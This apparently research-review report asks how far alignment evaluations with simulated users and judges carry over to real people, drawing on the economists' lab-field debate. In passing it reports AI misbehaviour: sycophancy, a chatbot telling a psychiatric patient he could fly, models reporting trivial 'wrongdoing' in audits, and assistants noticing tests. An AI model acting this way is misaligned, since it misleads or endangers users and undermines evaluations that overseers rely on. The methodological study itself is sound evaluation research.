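# How far results from simulated humans carry over to real people in AI alignment evaluation

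## Simulated people in alignment evaluation and the two gaps to real use

An alignment evaluation tests whether an AI system behaves as the people who build and use it intend. Capability tests measure how much the system can do. An assistant that solves hard physics problems may still tell a user that a wrong answer is right because the user seems attached to it, and a physics exam would not reveal this. Many alignment evaluations now use a language model, or a simpler mathematical rule, in place of the person who would otherwise talk to the assistant, rate its answers or change their opinion after the conversation. Researchers have begun to run some of the same tests with real people to see how far the findings hold, with mixed results so far.

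In this report, a *simulated person* is any model that stands in for a human in an evaluation, and the *simulator* is the system that produces that person's words, choices or ratings. The *assistant* is the AI system under test. A *participant* is a real person who has knowingly joined a study, and an *ordinary user* is a real person using an AI system for their own purposes.

### Why an evaluation needs a person

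Most influential benchmarks send a fixed prompt to a model and score the response. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of evidence about alignment: the model itself, single responses, interaction over several turns, and deployment inside a working organization. In the paper's audit of eleven benchmarks, only four dealt with interaction, and those four covered largely different aspects of it. The paper describes the behaviour of a deployed system as B = f(M, S, C), where B is the behaviour, M is the model's weights, S is the scaffolding around the model (prompt, memory, tools, interface), and C is the context, including who the users are. Evidence about M alone cannot establish B unless S and C are fixed or irrelevant. A simulated user is an easy way to supply part of C.

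Several properties that matter for alignment appear only when a model interacts with someone. Testing for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy, requires a user who has their own view and preferably keeps it when contradicted. Testing for manipulation requires someone whose mind could be changed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured whether participants' beliefs, on a scale from 0 to 100, strengthened or crossed the midpoint. It also measured whether the model got people to act, and compared the model's effects with those of a static flip card.

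Failures of honesty can also take several turns to appear. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested four assistants for human-like conduct such as claims to have feelings or a body. In one exchange, an assistant told a user who was anxious at parties that deep breaths had helped it too. For most of the behaviours, more than half of the first appearances came between the second and fifth turns, so a single-prompt test would have missed them. Testing safe task completion also requires a conversation. An agent that handles refunds has to find out what the customer wants and refuse what company policy forbids, so the customer-service benchmark τ-bench includes a simulated customer.

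Oversight also needs a person to decide whether to believe what a system says. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model argue opposite sides of technical questions in front of judges. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Weaker language models acting as judges mostly showed no comparable gain, and some did worse.

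### User, judge and target of influence

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, describe two roles for a simulated person in an evaluation: writing the user's side of the conversation and rating the result. In persuasion research, a simulated person can have a third role, as the target of the persuasion.

Petri, an open-source auditing tool that the AI developer Anthropic released in October 2025, uses simulated users. A researcher writes a short plain-language instruction describing a situation to explore. An "auditor" model then plans an approach, writes the user's messages, and invents the assistant's tools and their outputs. It can also rewind the conversation and try something else. A separate model scores the final transcript for sycophancy, deception and other faults. The first trial covered 14 models and 111 instructions,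 and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios. Anthropic has used the tool on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 and has now handed its development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit.

An auditor that has to invent a plausible world from nothing tends to produce contrived situations. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) addresses this limitation by starting from transcripts of real coding sessions. In Petri's first trial, some models tried to report corporate "wrongdoing" that consisted of putting sugar in candy, which Anthropic took as a hint that the models were following the cues of a story. Assistants can also often tell that they are being tested.

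Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the fullest example of simulated judges in *PRISM-X*. They invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated language models two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which, then ranked and scored them. GPT-4o also played each of the 530 people on the same materials, using their profile from the earlier study. This makes *PRISM-X* a *paired study*, one that runs the same tasks and assistants with both simulated people and participants. The simulated judges recovered the overall order of the models, but they matched people's individual verdicts far less closely than people matched their own. Petri's scoring model is also a judge, but it replaces a researcher applying a list of criteria. A simulated member of the public has to reproduce one person's preferences, and only that person can say whether it has succeeded.

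*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) simulates people as targets of influence. After every message from a persuading model, real participants rated how far they agreed with a claim, such as that social media are making people stupid. About half hardly changed their views, while the rest shifted a good deal early on and then moved partway back. Language models simply instructed to play the person being persuaded did not reproduce this pattern. Their dialogues scored about 65 on a 100-point scale of human-likeness, compared with 80 for real dialogues and 81 for those with a purpose-built simulated target, although another language model did the scoring. The plainly instructed models were also swayed by a naive persuader that moved the purpose-built target slightly in the wrong direction. A developer relying on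 them could have mistaken a crude technique for an effective one.

The effect of a simulation error depends on the simulated person's role. When the simulated person plays a user, the evaluation measures the assistant's behavior, so an unrealistic message matters only if it makes the assistant behave differently. A stilted but insistent user may be good enough to test whether an assistant will ever abandon a correct answer. When the simulated person is the judge or the target, the evaluation measures that person's verdict or change of mind, so an error in the simulation directly affects the result.

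### Formulas and personas

The simplest simulated person is an equation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which a system infers what people value from their choices between pairs of outputs, commonly assumes that people are *Boltzmann-rational*: they pick the better option more often than the worse one, and more reliably as the difference grows. If A and B are worth r(A) and r(B) to a person, the probability of choosing A is

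P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[r(A) − r(B)]))

where β stands for the person's reliability. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss. At β = 1, an advantage of one unit gives A a 73% chance, and an advantage of three units gives it 95%. Standard methods, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), treat β as one fixed number for the noisiness of all feedback. The assumption has a consequence for sycophancy. If people reliably choose the flattering answer, the formula has no way to register a bias and records that they value flattery.

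Researchers can also fit such a model to behaviour. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used imitation learning to build a simulated Minecraft player and tested an assistant with it. The assistant has to guess which house the player wants to build. The simulated player took about 200 actions alone and 158 with the assistant. The direction of the result held for real players, who also took significantly fewer actions with the assistant.

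Equations cannot hold a conversation, so some evaluations simulate people with a language model that is given a persona. Its instructions may be a scenario and some rules of style, as in the tests by Ibrahim and colleagues, or a profile of one individual, as in PRISM-X. The purpose-built target of Moore and colleagues is a hybrid in which an explicit network of beliefs does the updating and a language model supplies the words. Personas are more realistic than equations, but their assumptions are harder to inspect. Anyone can read the assumptions in a formula, while those of a persona lie in the training of the model that plays it and become visible only when it is compared with people.

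*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared simulated users with real ones in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Language models wrote the user's next message at points where the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Among users who replied, real ones pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. One GPT-based simulator pushed back after 27.1% of each. Its response depended mainly on whether the assistant's position was correct, as judged by another model. In an exchange about black holes, the real user repeated a mistaken argument that the assistant had just endorsed, while the simulator, playing the same user, refuted it.

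A sycophancy test built on that simulator would apply pressure mostly when the assistant is wrong and should give way. Another GPT-based simulator and two Claude models responded to disagreement more like real users, though they pushed back too often overall.

### Why researchers simulate

Evaluators simulate people to save money and time. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour for sessions that lasted 52 minutes on average, which comes to roughly £5,500 for 530 people before any other expense, and a new set of models would need a new round of sessions. Anthropic says testing a new hypothesis with Petri takes "minutes of hands-on effort". Ibrahim and colleagues generated 960 five-turn conversations for each of their four assistants and can do the same for the next one, while they ran their check with 1,101 human participants only once.

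They also cite repeatability, since large studies with people are hard to run twice. This advantage is real but smaller than it looks, because many simulators are commercial products that change while researchers are using them. Huang, for example, could not pin the versions of the models in the study.

The ethical reason for simulating people is the hardest to dispute. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) mentions a case in which ChatGPT told a psychiatric patient that he could jump off a 19-storey building and fly if he believed hard enough. Developers need to know whether a new model would do the same, but no responsible researcher would recruit a person in that state to find out. Petri's scenarios therefore include simulated users with delusions. The same ethical concern makes it hard to check these simulations against real people,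 so the evidence that they are realistic is likely to be weakest for the most harmful cases.

### From the simulated person to the ordinary user

Evaluators who use simulated people usually want to say something about ordinary users, and the inference has two steps: from simulated people to participants, and from participants to ordinary users. Take one measurement, say the share of conversations in which an assistant gives way to a user who is mistaken. The *simulation gap* is the difference between the result with simulated people and the same result with participants. The *lab-field gap* is the difference between the result with participants and the same result among ordinary users. Written as signed differences, the two add up to the total error:

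(simulated − participants) + (participants − ordinary users) = simulated − ordinary users

The two gaps can therefore cancel. If the assistant gives way in 15% of conversations with pushy simulated users, 10% with polite participants and 15% with ordinary users who care about the answer, a direct comparison of simulated and ordinary users will show no difference. That agreement may disappear when the simulator changes. Huang's direct comparison of simulated users with logs of real use can show that a discrepancy exists, but not how much of it would remain if the real people had been participants in a study.

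A sycophancy result can also hold for recruited participants but fail in real use. Suppose an assistant wrongly sides with simulated users in 10% of conversations about quarrels with a partner. Researchers recruit participants to act out the same quarrels in fresh sessions and find 10% again, so the simulation gap is zero. After release, people bring their own quarrels to an assistant that has stored months of their conversations, and the rate doubles. Neither the simulated users nor the participants had a history with the assistant or a relationship to lose.

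The example is invented, but some evidence supports its parts. Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of chatbot use from 38 people and measured how access to this material changed the advice that five models gave. Memory profiles distilled from the conversations increased overly agreeable answers by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. In a control experiment in *PersistBench* (2026), removing the stored memories reduced sycophancy in all five models tested. However, Jain's 38 participants knew that researchers would analyse their chats, so the study identifies a likely cause of a lab-field gap but does not measure one.

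Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analyzed about 38,000 conversations with ordinary users. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they did not. These are correlations, and the classifier was itself a Claude model. Even so, the results suggest that a single sycophancy rate measured in a laboratory will depend heavily on which topics the researchers chose and how readily their participants pushed back.

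The best-known practical example only loosely fits this kind of failure. In April 2025 OpenAI released a markedly sycophantic update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline evaluations had generally looked good and that the small group of users in a live trial had seemed to like the model, though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. None of the evaluations used to decide on the launch tracked sycophancy, so there was no laboratory result on it to carry over to real use. The live trial did not reveal the problem either, because it recorded whether users liked the answers.

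Economists have long argued about the lab-field gap. In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, Levitt and List (2007) used the word *generalizability* for the principle that laboratory findings extend to the outside world, and named moral concerns, scrutiny, context, self-selection and stakes as reasons they might not. The same factors can be tested as causes of the simulation gap, since a simulated person also differs from a participant in what it knows, what it stands to lose and whom it represents.

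## The economists' dispute over laboratory and field results

The economists' argument began with games played for small sums. In the dictator game, one player receives some money, often $10, and decides how much to give to a stranger. More than 60 percent of players usually give something, and the average gift is about a fifth of the total. In similar games, players trust strangers with their money or pay into a common fund. Many economists read these results as evidence that fairness and altruism matter in real markets too. Levitt and List, both at the University of Chicago, doubted that a laboratory could measure how much concern for others affects behaviour elsewhere, though they did not deny that people have such concern.

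### Levitt and List's model

Their argument uses a small model of choice. Person i picks an action a, and the value of that action to the person (its utility) is

U_i(a, v, n, s) = M_i(a, v, n, s) + W_i(a, v)

W is the action's effect on the person's wealth. M is the moral payoff, a nonmonetary cost or benefit such as guilt over an unfair act. The stakes, v, are the amount of money that depends on the decision. They affect both W and M, because a larger sum gives the person more to gain and usually does more harm to whoever loses it. Two variables affect only M: n, the strength of the social norms or laws against the action, and s, the level of scrutiny, which covers both how closely others watch and how much attention is paid to how the person decides.

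When a choice has no moral side, such as picking between a stock fund and a bond fund, people in the model simply maximize their wealth. When the most profitable action is morally wrong, they give up some money to act more morally, and they give up more when the norm is stronger or they are watched more closely. Suppose a trader can gain $20 by passing off a worn card as a good one, but would give up $12 to avoid cheating in private and $30 to avoid cheating in front of an experimenter. The trader will cheat at the market and deal honestly in the laboratory, even though the trader's character is the same in both places.

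Levitt and List make a weaker prediction about stakes. They expect money to count for more, relative to fairness, as the sums grow, but they allow for exceptions because the moral cost grows too. If the trader's gain from cheating rises to $200, he will cheat even in the laboratory if the moral cost under observation rises only to $60, but not if it rises to $300.

Two of Levitt and List's five factors, context and self-selection, have no symbols in the formula. Context includes the habits and norms that people bring to the experiment, which can change n or even what game they think they are playing. Self-selection determines whose M and W the experiment measures. Levitt and List also point to the artificial limits that experimenters put on choices. When the rules of a dictator game let players take money from the stranger as well as give it, players give little.

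They conclude that laboratory experiments will usually overstate generosity, because the sums are small and participants know that a researcher is watching. Experiments can also understate it, since a parent acting in front of a child may feel more scrutiny than any experimenter could create.

A weakness of the model is that nobody observes M directly, so a suitable change in M can explain almost any difference between laboratory and field results after the fact. To test the model, researchers have to change scrutiny or norms while keeping the people and the task as constant as possible.

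### The sports-card study

List attempted this in a 2006 study of sports-card dealers, and the study became the most disputed evidence in the debate. He used a gift-exchange game, in which a buyer offers a price and the seller then chooses what quality of goods to supply. Better goods cost the seller more, and the rules don't require the seller to reward a high offer. A purely selfish seller who will never meet the buyer again would supply the lowest quality at any price.

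He first ran the standard game in a laboratory with experienced traders. Like the students in earlier experiments, they gave better quality to buyers who offered more. He then had the traders sell real baseball cards, still in the laboratory. The value of these cards depends on small flaws that an untrained buyer cannot easily see. Professional graders later assessed the cards, and the traders had again given better ones to buyers who offered more.

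List ran the last stage on the floor of a card show. He sent buyers to the dealers' tables with instructions to offer different prices for cards of different quality, and the dealers did not know they were in an experiment. When dealers believed the buyer could not have the card graded, or expected little further business, the price offered had almost no relationship to the card's quality. Dealers supplied high-quality cards only when a buyer could verify the quality and might come back.

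In *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, Al-Ubaydli and List (2013) explain how the design separates fairness from reputation. Local dealers had at least as much reason as visiting ones to protect their reputations. A card-grading service also arrived during the study, so List could compare dealers before it was announced, after the announcement, and once it was operating. Before the announcement, neither local nor visiting dealers rewarded generous buyers. Reciprocity appeared as reputation came to matter more. On this reading, much of what looked like fairness in the laboratory was a concern for reputation that the experimenter had failed to remove.

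Dealers from the same market took part at every stage, so differences between students and professionals cannot explain the result. The artificial goods of the standard game cannot explain it either, because the study introduced real cards while still in the laboratory. However, moving to the show floor changed the dealers' surroundings and also removed their awareness of being studied, and the study cannot fully separate the two.

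### Camerer's reply

Colin Camerer, a behavioural economist at the California Institute of Technology, answered Levitt and List in a paper that circulated from 2010. Al-Ubaydli and List quote its main claims in their response, as do Kessler and Vesterlund in theirs, *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* (2015).

Camerer begins by distinguishing two views of what an experiment is for. On what he calls the policy view, an experiment should help forecast what will happen in a particular place, so it matters whether the result carries over. On the science view, an experiment is meant to reveal general principles, with no particular setting in mind, so whether laboratory results generalize to the field is "both irrelevant and often unknowable and distracting".

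He also argues that hardly any of the features Levitt and List criticize are essential to laboratory work. Experimenters can raise the stakes, recruit professionals or describe a task in familiar terms. Only observing the participants is hard to avoid, because rules protecting human subjects usually require it. If he is right, the criticism applies to particular experiments rather than the method.

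Camerer also sets a modest standard for success. Students in a simulated currency market can trade differently from professionals, as long as the difference between the two groups is about the same in the laboratory as on a real trading floor.

His last premise is that no replicated evidence shows laboratory results failing to match the central features of field data when the experimenter has deliberately built the laboratory task to resemble the field. According to *Generalizing from Lab Experiments* (2024), a student essay on the dispute, he counted more than twenty comparisons with good agreement and two with very different results.

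The sports-card study was an obvious obstacle to this claim, and Camerer re-analysed its data. He concentrated on a small part that he considered the closest match between laboratory and field. When he applied statistical tests that economists seldom use, some of List's significant results became only marginally significant. Al-Ubaydli and List object that he set aside hundreds of observations, including those from before grading was announced, when dealers showed no reciprocity. Both sides agree that dealers supplied much lower quality on the show floor than in the laboratory for the same prices, which is already a lab-field gap. Camerer's tests raise doubts about whether dealers also stopped responding to price on the show floor, but a marginal result in a reduced sample does not show that they responded equally in both places.

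Even some authors sympathetic to laboratory experiments dispute the science view. Kessler and Vesterlund argue that a general principle must hold in other settings with similar features, in direction if not in size. Economists' own papers support them. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, examined 52 articles in leading journals that used abstract social preference games and contained no field data. In 34 of these, the authors named real settings to which they expected the games to relate, from charity to labour relations. Naming a setting is a weaker claim than forecasting behaviour in it, but these authors clearly wanted their results to apply outside the laboratory.

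Camerer's claim about the record is hard to refute because it applies only when the laboratory closely resembles the field. In a study that Al-Ubaydli and List discuss, for example, Stoop and colleagues (2012) gave recreational fishermen a fishing task with the same incentives as a standard game about contributing to a common fund. People usually cooperate in that game, but the fishermen hardly cooperated in the fishing task. When the researchers ran the standard game itself, the results were much the same in the laboratory and in the field, so the contrast came from the nature of the task rather than from the fishermen or their surroundings. A defender of Camerer can reply that the fishing task and the standard game did not resemble each other closely enough. Yet the two are the same game in economic theory, and an experimenter relying on theory alone would have expected the same behaviour.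 The claim is useful only if researchers can say which features have to match before they see the field result.

### Causal triples and the sales-tax example

Al-Ubaydli and List's answer includes a formal account of what it means to generalize. An outcome Y depends on a variable of interest X and on everything else that affects it, Z, so that Y = f(X, Z). A *causal triple* (x, x′, z) describes a change in X from x to x′ while the other conditions stay at z. The effect of that change is

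g(x, x′, z) = f(x′, z) − f(x, z)

Their example is a researcher who wants to know whether raising the sales tax from 10 to 15 percent would increase revenue in a city with a mean income of $30,000. For simplicity, they assume that mean income is the only other condition that matters. The *target space* is the set of triples (current tax rate, new tax rate, mean income) that the researcher wants to know about. Here its only member is (10%, 15%, $30,000).

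No city with a mean income of $30,000 is available, so the researcher uses two cities with a mean income of $20,000 and two with $35,000, and raises the tax in one randomly chosen city of each pair. At both income levels, the city with the higher tax collects more revenue. The researcher then raises their estimate of the probability that a higher tax would increase revenue at $30,000 from 0.5 to 0.6. This revision is a generalization, because the experiment produced no data at that income.

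A researcher treats the results as having *zero generalizability* if they would not change any of the researcher's beliefs about cities outside the experiment. Under *local generalizability*, the results also inform beliefs about conditions very close to the observed ones, such as a mean income of $35,100. This holds if the effect changes smoothly with income. *Global generalizability* extends the results to distant conditions, such as a mean income of $30,000, and requires the much stronger assumption that even a large change in conditions makes little difference to the effect.

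The argument for field experiments depends on the definition of a *natural setting*, which is a triple that could plausibly exist without any scientific investigation. A charity paying its telephone fundraisers by results qualifies, but a student dividing an experimenter's $10 with a stranger does not. If results generalize globally, neither kind of experiment has a clear advantage. If they generalize only locally, field experiments are more useful because their results extend to other natural settings, whereas laboratory results extend mostly to other laboratories. If results don't generalize at all, we still learn about one real setting from a field experiment.

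Al-Ubaydli and List illustrate the local case with research on fundraising. In laboratory experiments, Rondeau and List (2008) found little sign that announcing a large initial donation encouraged others to give. But the method worked well when they then tried it in a mailing to 3,000 supporters of the Sierra Club of Canada.

The formal account makes hidden assumptions visible, but it provides no way to measure the distance between an experiment's setting and the setting to which its results are applied. Incomes can be compared on a single scale, but a card show, a charity and a labour market differ in many ways at once, and researchers seldom know which differences matter. A field experiment can be as far from its target as a laboratory experiment. Levitt and List had warned against extending findings about sports-card traders to other markets without a theory.

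Al-Ubaydli and List also accept that laboratory results sometimes match field results well. In Vernon Smith's 1962 market experiments, prices and quantities soon came close to the levels competitive theory predicts, and List later found a similar tendency among traders in real markets. Al-Ubaydli and List expect laboratory and field results to agree when moral concerns are absent, the task is easy, experience and the choice of participants matter little, and the laboratory reproduces the important parts of the real problem.

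List (2026), in *Don’t Give Up on Lab Experiments*, now defends laboratories against economists who would abandon them. The share of laboratory experiments in the *American Economic Review*, a leading journal, has more than halved since 2000. His revised model gives a person's utility as

U = (1 − ψ)π + ψM

where π is the material payoff, M is again the moral part, and ψ is the weight on M, between 0 and 1. Knowing about the study increases ψ. Scrutiny thus makes people care less about money as well as more about how they appear.

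List divides the difference between a laboratory effect and the effect in the market under study into four parts:

laboratory effect − market effect = Δ_S + Δ_E + Δ_A + Δ_P

Researchers can investigate the gap between lab and field results as a sum of four parts, which come from studying a different population (S), the artificial environment (E), participants' awareness of being studied (A) and their decision to take part (P). These parts need not be independent. If awareness affects students more than professionals, for example, the size of A depends on which group the researcher studies.

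### Correlations between laboratory and field

The most direct evidence comes from studies that observe the same people in the laboratory and in the field. Researchers usually report a correlation, which is 0 when generosity in the laboratory has no linear relationship with generosity outside it and 1 when one predicts the other perfectly. The correlation measures whether the people who are more generous than others in the laboratory are also more generous than others outside it, so it can be high even if everyone gives more in the laboratory.

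The two sides interpret a study by Benz and Meier (2008) differently. Students at the University of Zurich regularly decide whether to give to two social funds. In an experiment, the researchers gave students money and offered them the same choice. Giving in the two settings correlated positively, but students who had never given to the funds gave away 75 percent of their experimental money. Camerer discusses the study in support of laboratory experiments, while Al-Ubaydli and List treat its result as an upper bound on real giving.

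List later studied secret price agreements between market sellers. Sellers broke these agreements more often when they did not know about the study than in closely controlled field treatments where they did. The average rate of cheating in the real market was closest to the rate in an abstract laboratory game with neutral wording. But individual sellers' cheating in that kind of game had little relation to their cheating elsewhere, and games with more of the market's context were better predictors. This comparison included only 17 sellers, so it is suggestive at most, but how realistic a game is may depend on whether it is used to estimate average behavior or to predict what individuals do.

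Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019), in *On the external validity of social preference games*, combined the earlier studies in a meta-analysis. The average correlation between behaviour in the game and behaviour outside it was 0.14, which means that one accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in the other. The correlations were statistically significant in 39.7 percent of cases.

Their own experiment was broader than most earlier ones. Participants came to a laboratory on three days in one week. On the first day, they reported how often they had done 20 kinds of helpful act, such as giving to charity or carrying a stranger's belongings. On the second, they played seven games of sharing, bargaining, trust and contribution. On the third, they did an unrelated task and then, after leaving the laboratory, met one of five situations the researchers had arranged, in which they could give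 money or help someone. Participants' choices in the games did not significantly explain either their behaviour outside the laboratory or their reports of past behaviour.

These results are hard to reconcile with Camerer's count of more than twenty successes. In the working-paper version, *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (2015), the two economists list 26 earlier studies that observed the same people in both settings. Seven found significant correlations, five found none, and fourteen had mixed results. They suspect that even this list is too favourable, because journals prefer positive findings. Part of the disagreement comes from the standard used, since two groups may give similar amounts on average even if a person's gift in one setting doesn't predict that person's gift in the other.

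Measurement noise can also make correlations low. One decision in a game and one encounter outside the laboratory are both noisy measures of generosity. If half the variation in each were noise, even a perfect underlying relationship would produce a correlation of only 0.5, and an observed 0.14 would correspond to an underlying correlation of 0.28, which is still weak.

The best support for Camerer's claim about resemblance comes from Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*. Their participants played a dictator game and returned a few days later for unrelated tasks, after which they received €15 in notes and small coins. On their way across a university square they met a woman collecting for a charity, who was working for the researchers. The games came in four versions, each closer than the last to this encounter:

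| Version of the game | Correlation with donations in the square |
|---|---|
| Standard game with another student | 0.21 |
| A charity receives the money | slightly below 0.21 |
| Participants also earn the money first | about 0.58 |
| A collector also asks in person | 0.65 |

Most of the increase came when participants had to earn the money they could give away. When they did not have to earn it, people who gave nothing in the square had given the charity an average of €1.96 out of €5 in the laboratory. Benz and Meier's students may have been generous partly because they too were giving away an experimenter's money. The last step, asking in person, added only 0.07, a difference that chance could easily produce.

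Making the game more like one act of giving improved its predictions of that act, but not of how the same people responded to an email about volunteering in a second field test. By the fourth version, participants were hearing nearly the same request in the game and the first field test, so the 0.65 partly reflects people repeating themselves. The study supports Camerer on the value of matching, but also shows that the benefit can be limited to the behavior being matched.

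Design matters in other areas too. List's 2026 paper cites a review of 86 studies of research methods by Holzmeister and colleagues (2024), which found that differences in experimental design and statistical analysis changed results more than differences between populations did. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla think it is still unresolved whether laboratory results carry over to the field, partly because economists have never agreed on what each game should predict. Researchers can therefore dismiss a failed correlation by saying that the game had a different purpose, and can justify almost any successful one with an analogy. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla try to compile an agreed list of targets from published papers and a survey of experimental economists. Such a list would make both harder.

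### Which arguments apply to simulated people

Levitt and List's model describes the people a simulator imitates, not the simulator itself. A language model playing a customer has no wealth to lose and loses no moral utility by lying, so it has no trade-off between W and M. It produces words that fit a description of someone who does. Evaluators can still use their model to identify conditions under which people's behaviour, and therefore the simulator's, should change. If real customers become more honest when a company records their calls, a simulated customer should become more honest when its instructions mention a recording. The economic theory does not guarantee that it will, or that the change will be the right size. Evaluators can check by varying the condition for human participants, varying its description in the simulator's instructions, and comparing the resulting changes in behaviour.

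Which people the simulator imitates also matters. The training text of a large language model very probably includes many reports of dictator games. A simulator that gives away $2 of an imaginary $10 may be reproducing the published average for laboratory participants. Its results would then match theirs, but would differ as much as theirs do from the behavior of people who give away their own money unobserved.

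Camerer's science view does little to excuse alignment evaluators from showing that their results carry over to real people. A developer who reports how often an assistant flatters simulated users normally wants to know how the assistant will behave after release, which is a policy question in Camerer's sense. The science view suits narrower claims, such as that an insistent user can make an assistant abandon a correct answer.

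His argument that experimenters can add missing features is more promising, since an evaluator can easily add almost anything to a simulated person's instructions. But the most effective change in Wang and Navarro-Martinez's study was having participants actually earn their money, and a simulator can only be told that the money was earned. The four games would be a good place to start testing whether telling a simulator this has the same effect as the work has on people.

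Camerer's modest standard of success applies well to simulated users. A comparison between two assistants holds even if simulated users don't behave exactly like real participants, as long as the simulation error is the same for both assistants. A paired study with a single assistant cannot test whether the errors are equal, because it measures the error for only one assistant.

Al-Ubaydli and List's framework carries over best, because it makes no assumptions about what the simulated person wants. X can be the version of the assistant, Y its rate of flattery, and Z can include who is talking to it. Replacing a participant with a language model changes Z, and the change is hard to regard as small because no series of slight steps, like the one from an income of $35,000 to $35,100, leads from a person to a simulator. Even two simulators from the same developer can differ sharply, as Huang's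 two GPT-based ones did. An evaluator who applies simulated results to people without human data is therefore assuming global generalizability. A paired study replaces part of that assumption with an observation in one setting, and the evaluator can then extend the result more cautiously to similar tasks and assistants.

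## Four things that can carry over: levels, effects, rankings and individual judgements

A simulated result can be wrong in one respect and right in another. A simulator that makes every assistant look better than it is may still help a developer choose between two assistants, but it would mislead them about whether the better one fails rarely enough to release.

Evaluators look for four kinds of result. A *level* is an average, such as the share of people an assistant helps to finish a task. An *effect* is a difference between conditions, such as the change in that share when the assistant can remember earlier conversations. A *ranking* puts several systems in order. An *individual judgement* is one person's response, such as the score a user gives an answer.

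### What each kind of result needs

Let p_A be the result for assistant A with participants and s_A the result with simulated people. The difference between them, e_A, is the simulation gap for that assistant, so s_A = p_A + e_A. The level carries over only if e_A is close to zero. When the evaluator compares two assistants, the errors partly cancel:

s_A − s_B = (p_A − p_B) + (e_A − e_B)

The size of the difference carries over if the two errors are equal. Even if they differ, the simulation will still rank A first when A is really the better assistant, as long as e_B − e_A is smaller than p_A − p_B.

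Suppose assistant A completes a booking for 60% of real participants and assistant B for 55%. If simulated users explain their needs more clearly than people do, and this adds 15 points to both, the results are 75% and 70%. Both levels are wrong, but A still leads by five points. But the clearer explanations might help B more, because B rarely asks a question when a request is vague. If they add 15 points to A and 23 to B, the results are 75% and 78%, and the developer picks the worse assistant. An error that is the same for every assistant doesn't change the ranking, but one that favours the worse assistant by more than the real difference reverses it.

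Running more simulated conversations would not help, because e_A and e_B would stay the same. A hundred thousand would remove almost all the influence of chance and leave the developer nearly certain that B is better.

Rankings can also stay correct under some errors that are not constant. If a simulated user succeeds in half of the cases where a participant would have failed, A's success rate rises from 60% to 80% and B's from 55% to 77.5%. The difference halves, but A still ranks above B, because with this kind of error a higher real success rate always produces a higher simulated one.

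Individual judgements are the hardest to carry over, because the error has to be small for each person separately. A simulator could swap an enthusiast's and a sceptic's scores for every assistant. The averages, effects and rankings would all stay exactly right, but the simulator could be wrong about both people every time.

### Sizes and directions

Armin Falk and James Heckman (2009) set out a framework that helps to explain when an error will depend on the condition under test. As Kessler and Vesterlund present it, an outcome has the form

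Y = f(X₁, X*)

where X₁ and X* play the same parts as X and Z in Al-Ubaydli and List's formula: the cause that the experimenter changes, and all the other causes.

The size of an effect carries over to a new background only if f is separable and linear in X₁. Separable means that the effect of X₁ does not depend on X*, and linear means that one more unit of X₁ has the same effect whatever the starting value of X₁. The function Y = 3X₁ + X* meets both conditions, since another unit of X₁ always adds three. The function Y = X₁ × X* is not separable, because another unit of X₁ adds X*. An experiment run at X* = 2 would therefore give the right direction but the wrong size for a setting where X* = 5. The direction would reverse only if X* were negative in the new setting.

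The direction of an effect therefore carries over under weaker conditions. Y has to be monotonic in X₁, meaning that more of X₁ never pushes Y the other way, and the change of background must not reverse the relationship. Kessler and Vesterlund argue that most laboratory experiments need only this. Few economists would expect the difference in revenue between two auction types in a laboratory to match the difference elsewhere, but they do expect the same type to raise more revenue. Levitt and List largely agree, as they too think directions are likely to generalize even where sizes do not.

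However, effects do sometimes reverse between the laboratory and the field, and Kessler and Vesterlund describe two cases. One involves Dutch auctions, in which the price starts high and falls until someone accepts it. Laboratory experiments found that they raised less money than sealed-bid auctions, but a field study by David Lucking-Reiley (1999) found that they raised more. Elena Katok and Anthony Kwasnica (2008) later traced the conflict to how fast the price fell, which was about 1 or 2 percent of its maximum per second in the laboratory and about 5 percent per day in the field. When they varied the speed in a laboratory, Dutch auctions raised less than sealed-bid auctions when the price fell quickly and more when it fell slowly, perhaps because bidders tired of waiting.

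The other reversal concerned charity auctions in which everyone pays their bid, win or lose. Theory and laboratory experiments suggested that these auctions raise more money than other fundraising methods, but in field studies they raised less. Many potential donors in the field stayed out of the auction, which participants in the laboratory could not do.

Kessler and Vesterlund, like Camerer, blame particular experiments rather than the laboratory method, but the experimenters learned what their experiments were missing only after field results had contradicted them. Simulated users who keep replying until a task is finished have the same limitation as bidders who cannot stay out of an auction. An assistant that asks ten careful questions might beat one that asks fewer when tested on these simulated users, but lose to it among real people who give up after the third question.

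### Ranking assistants with simulated users

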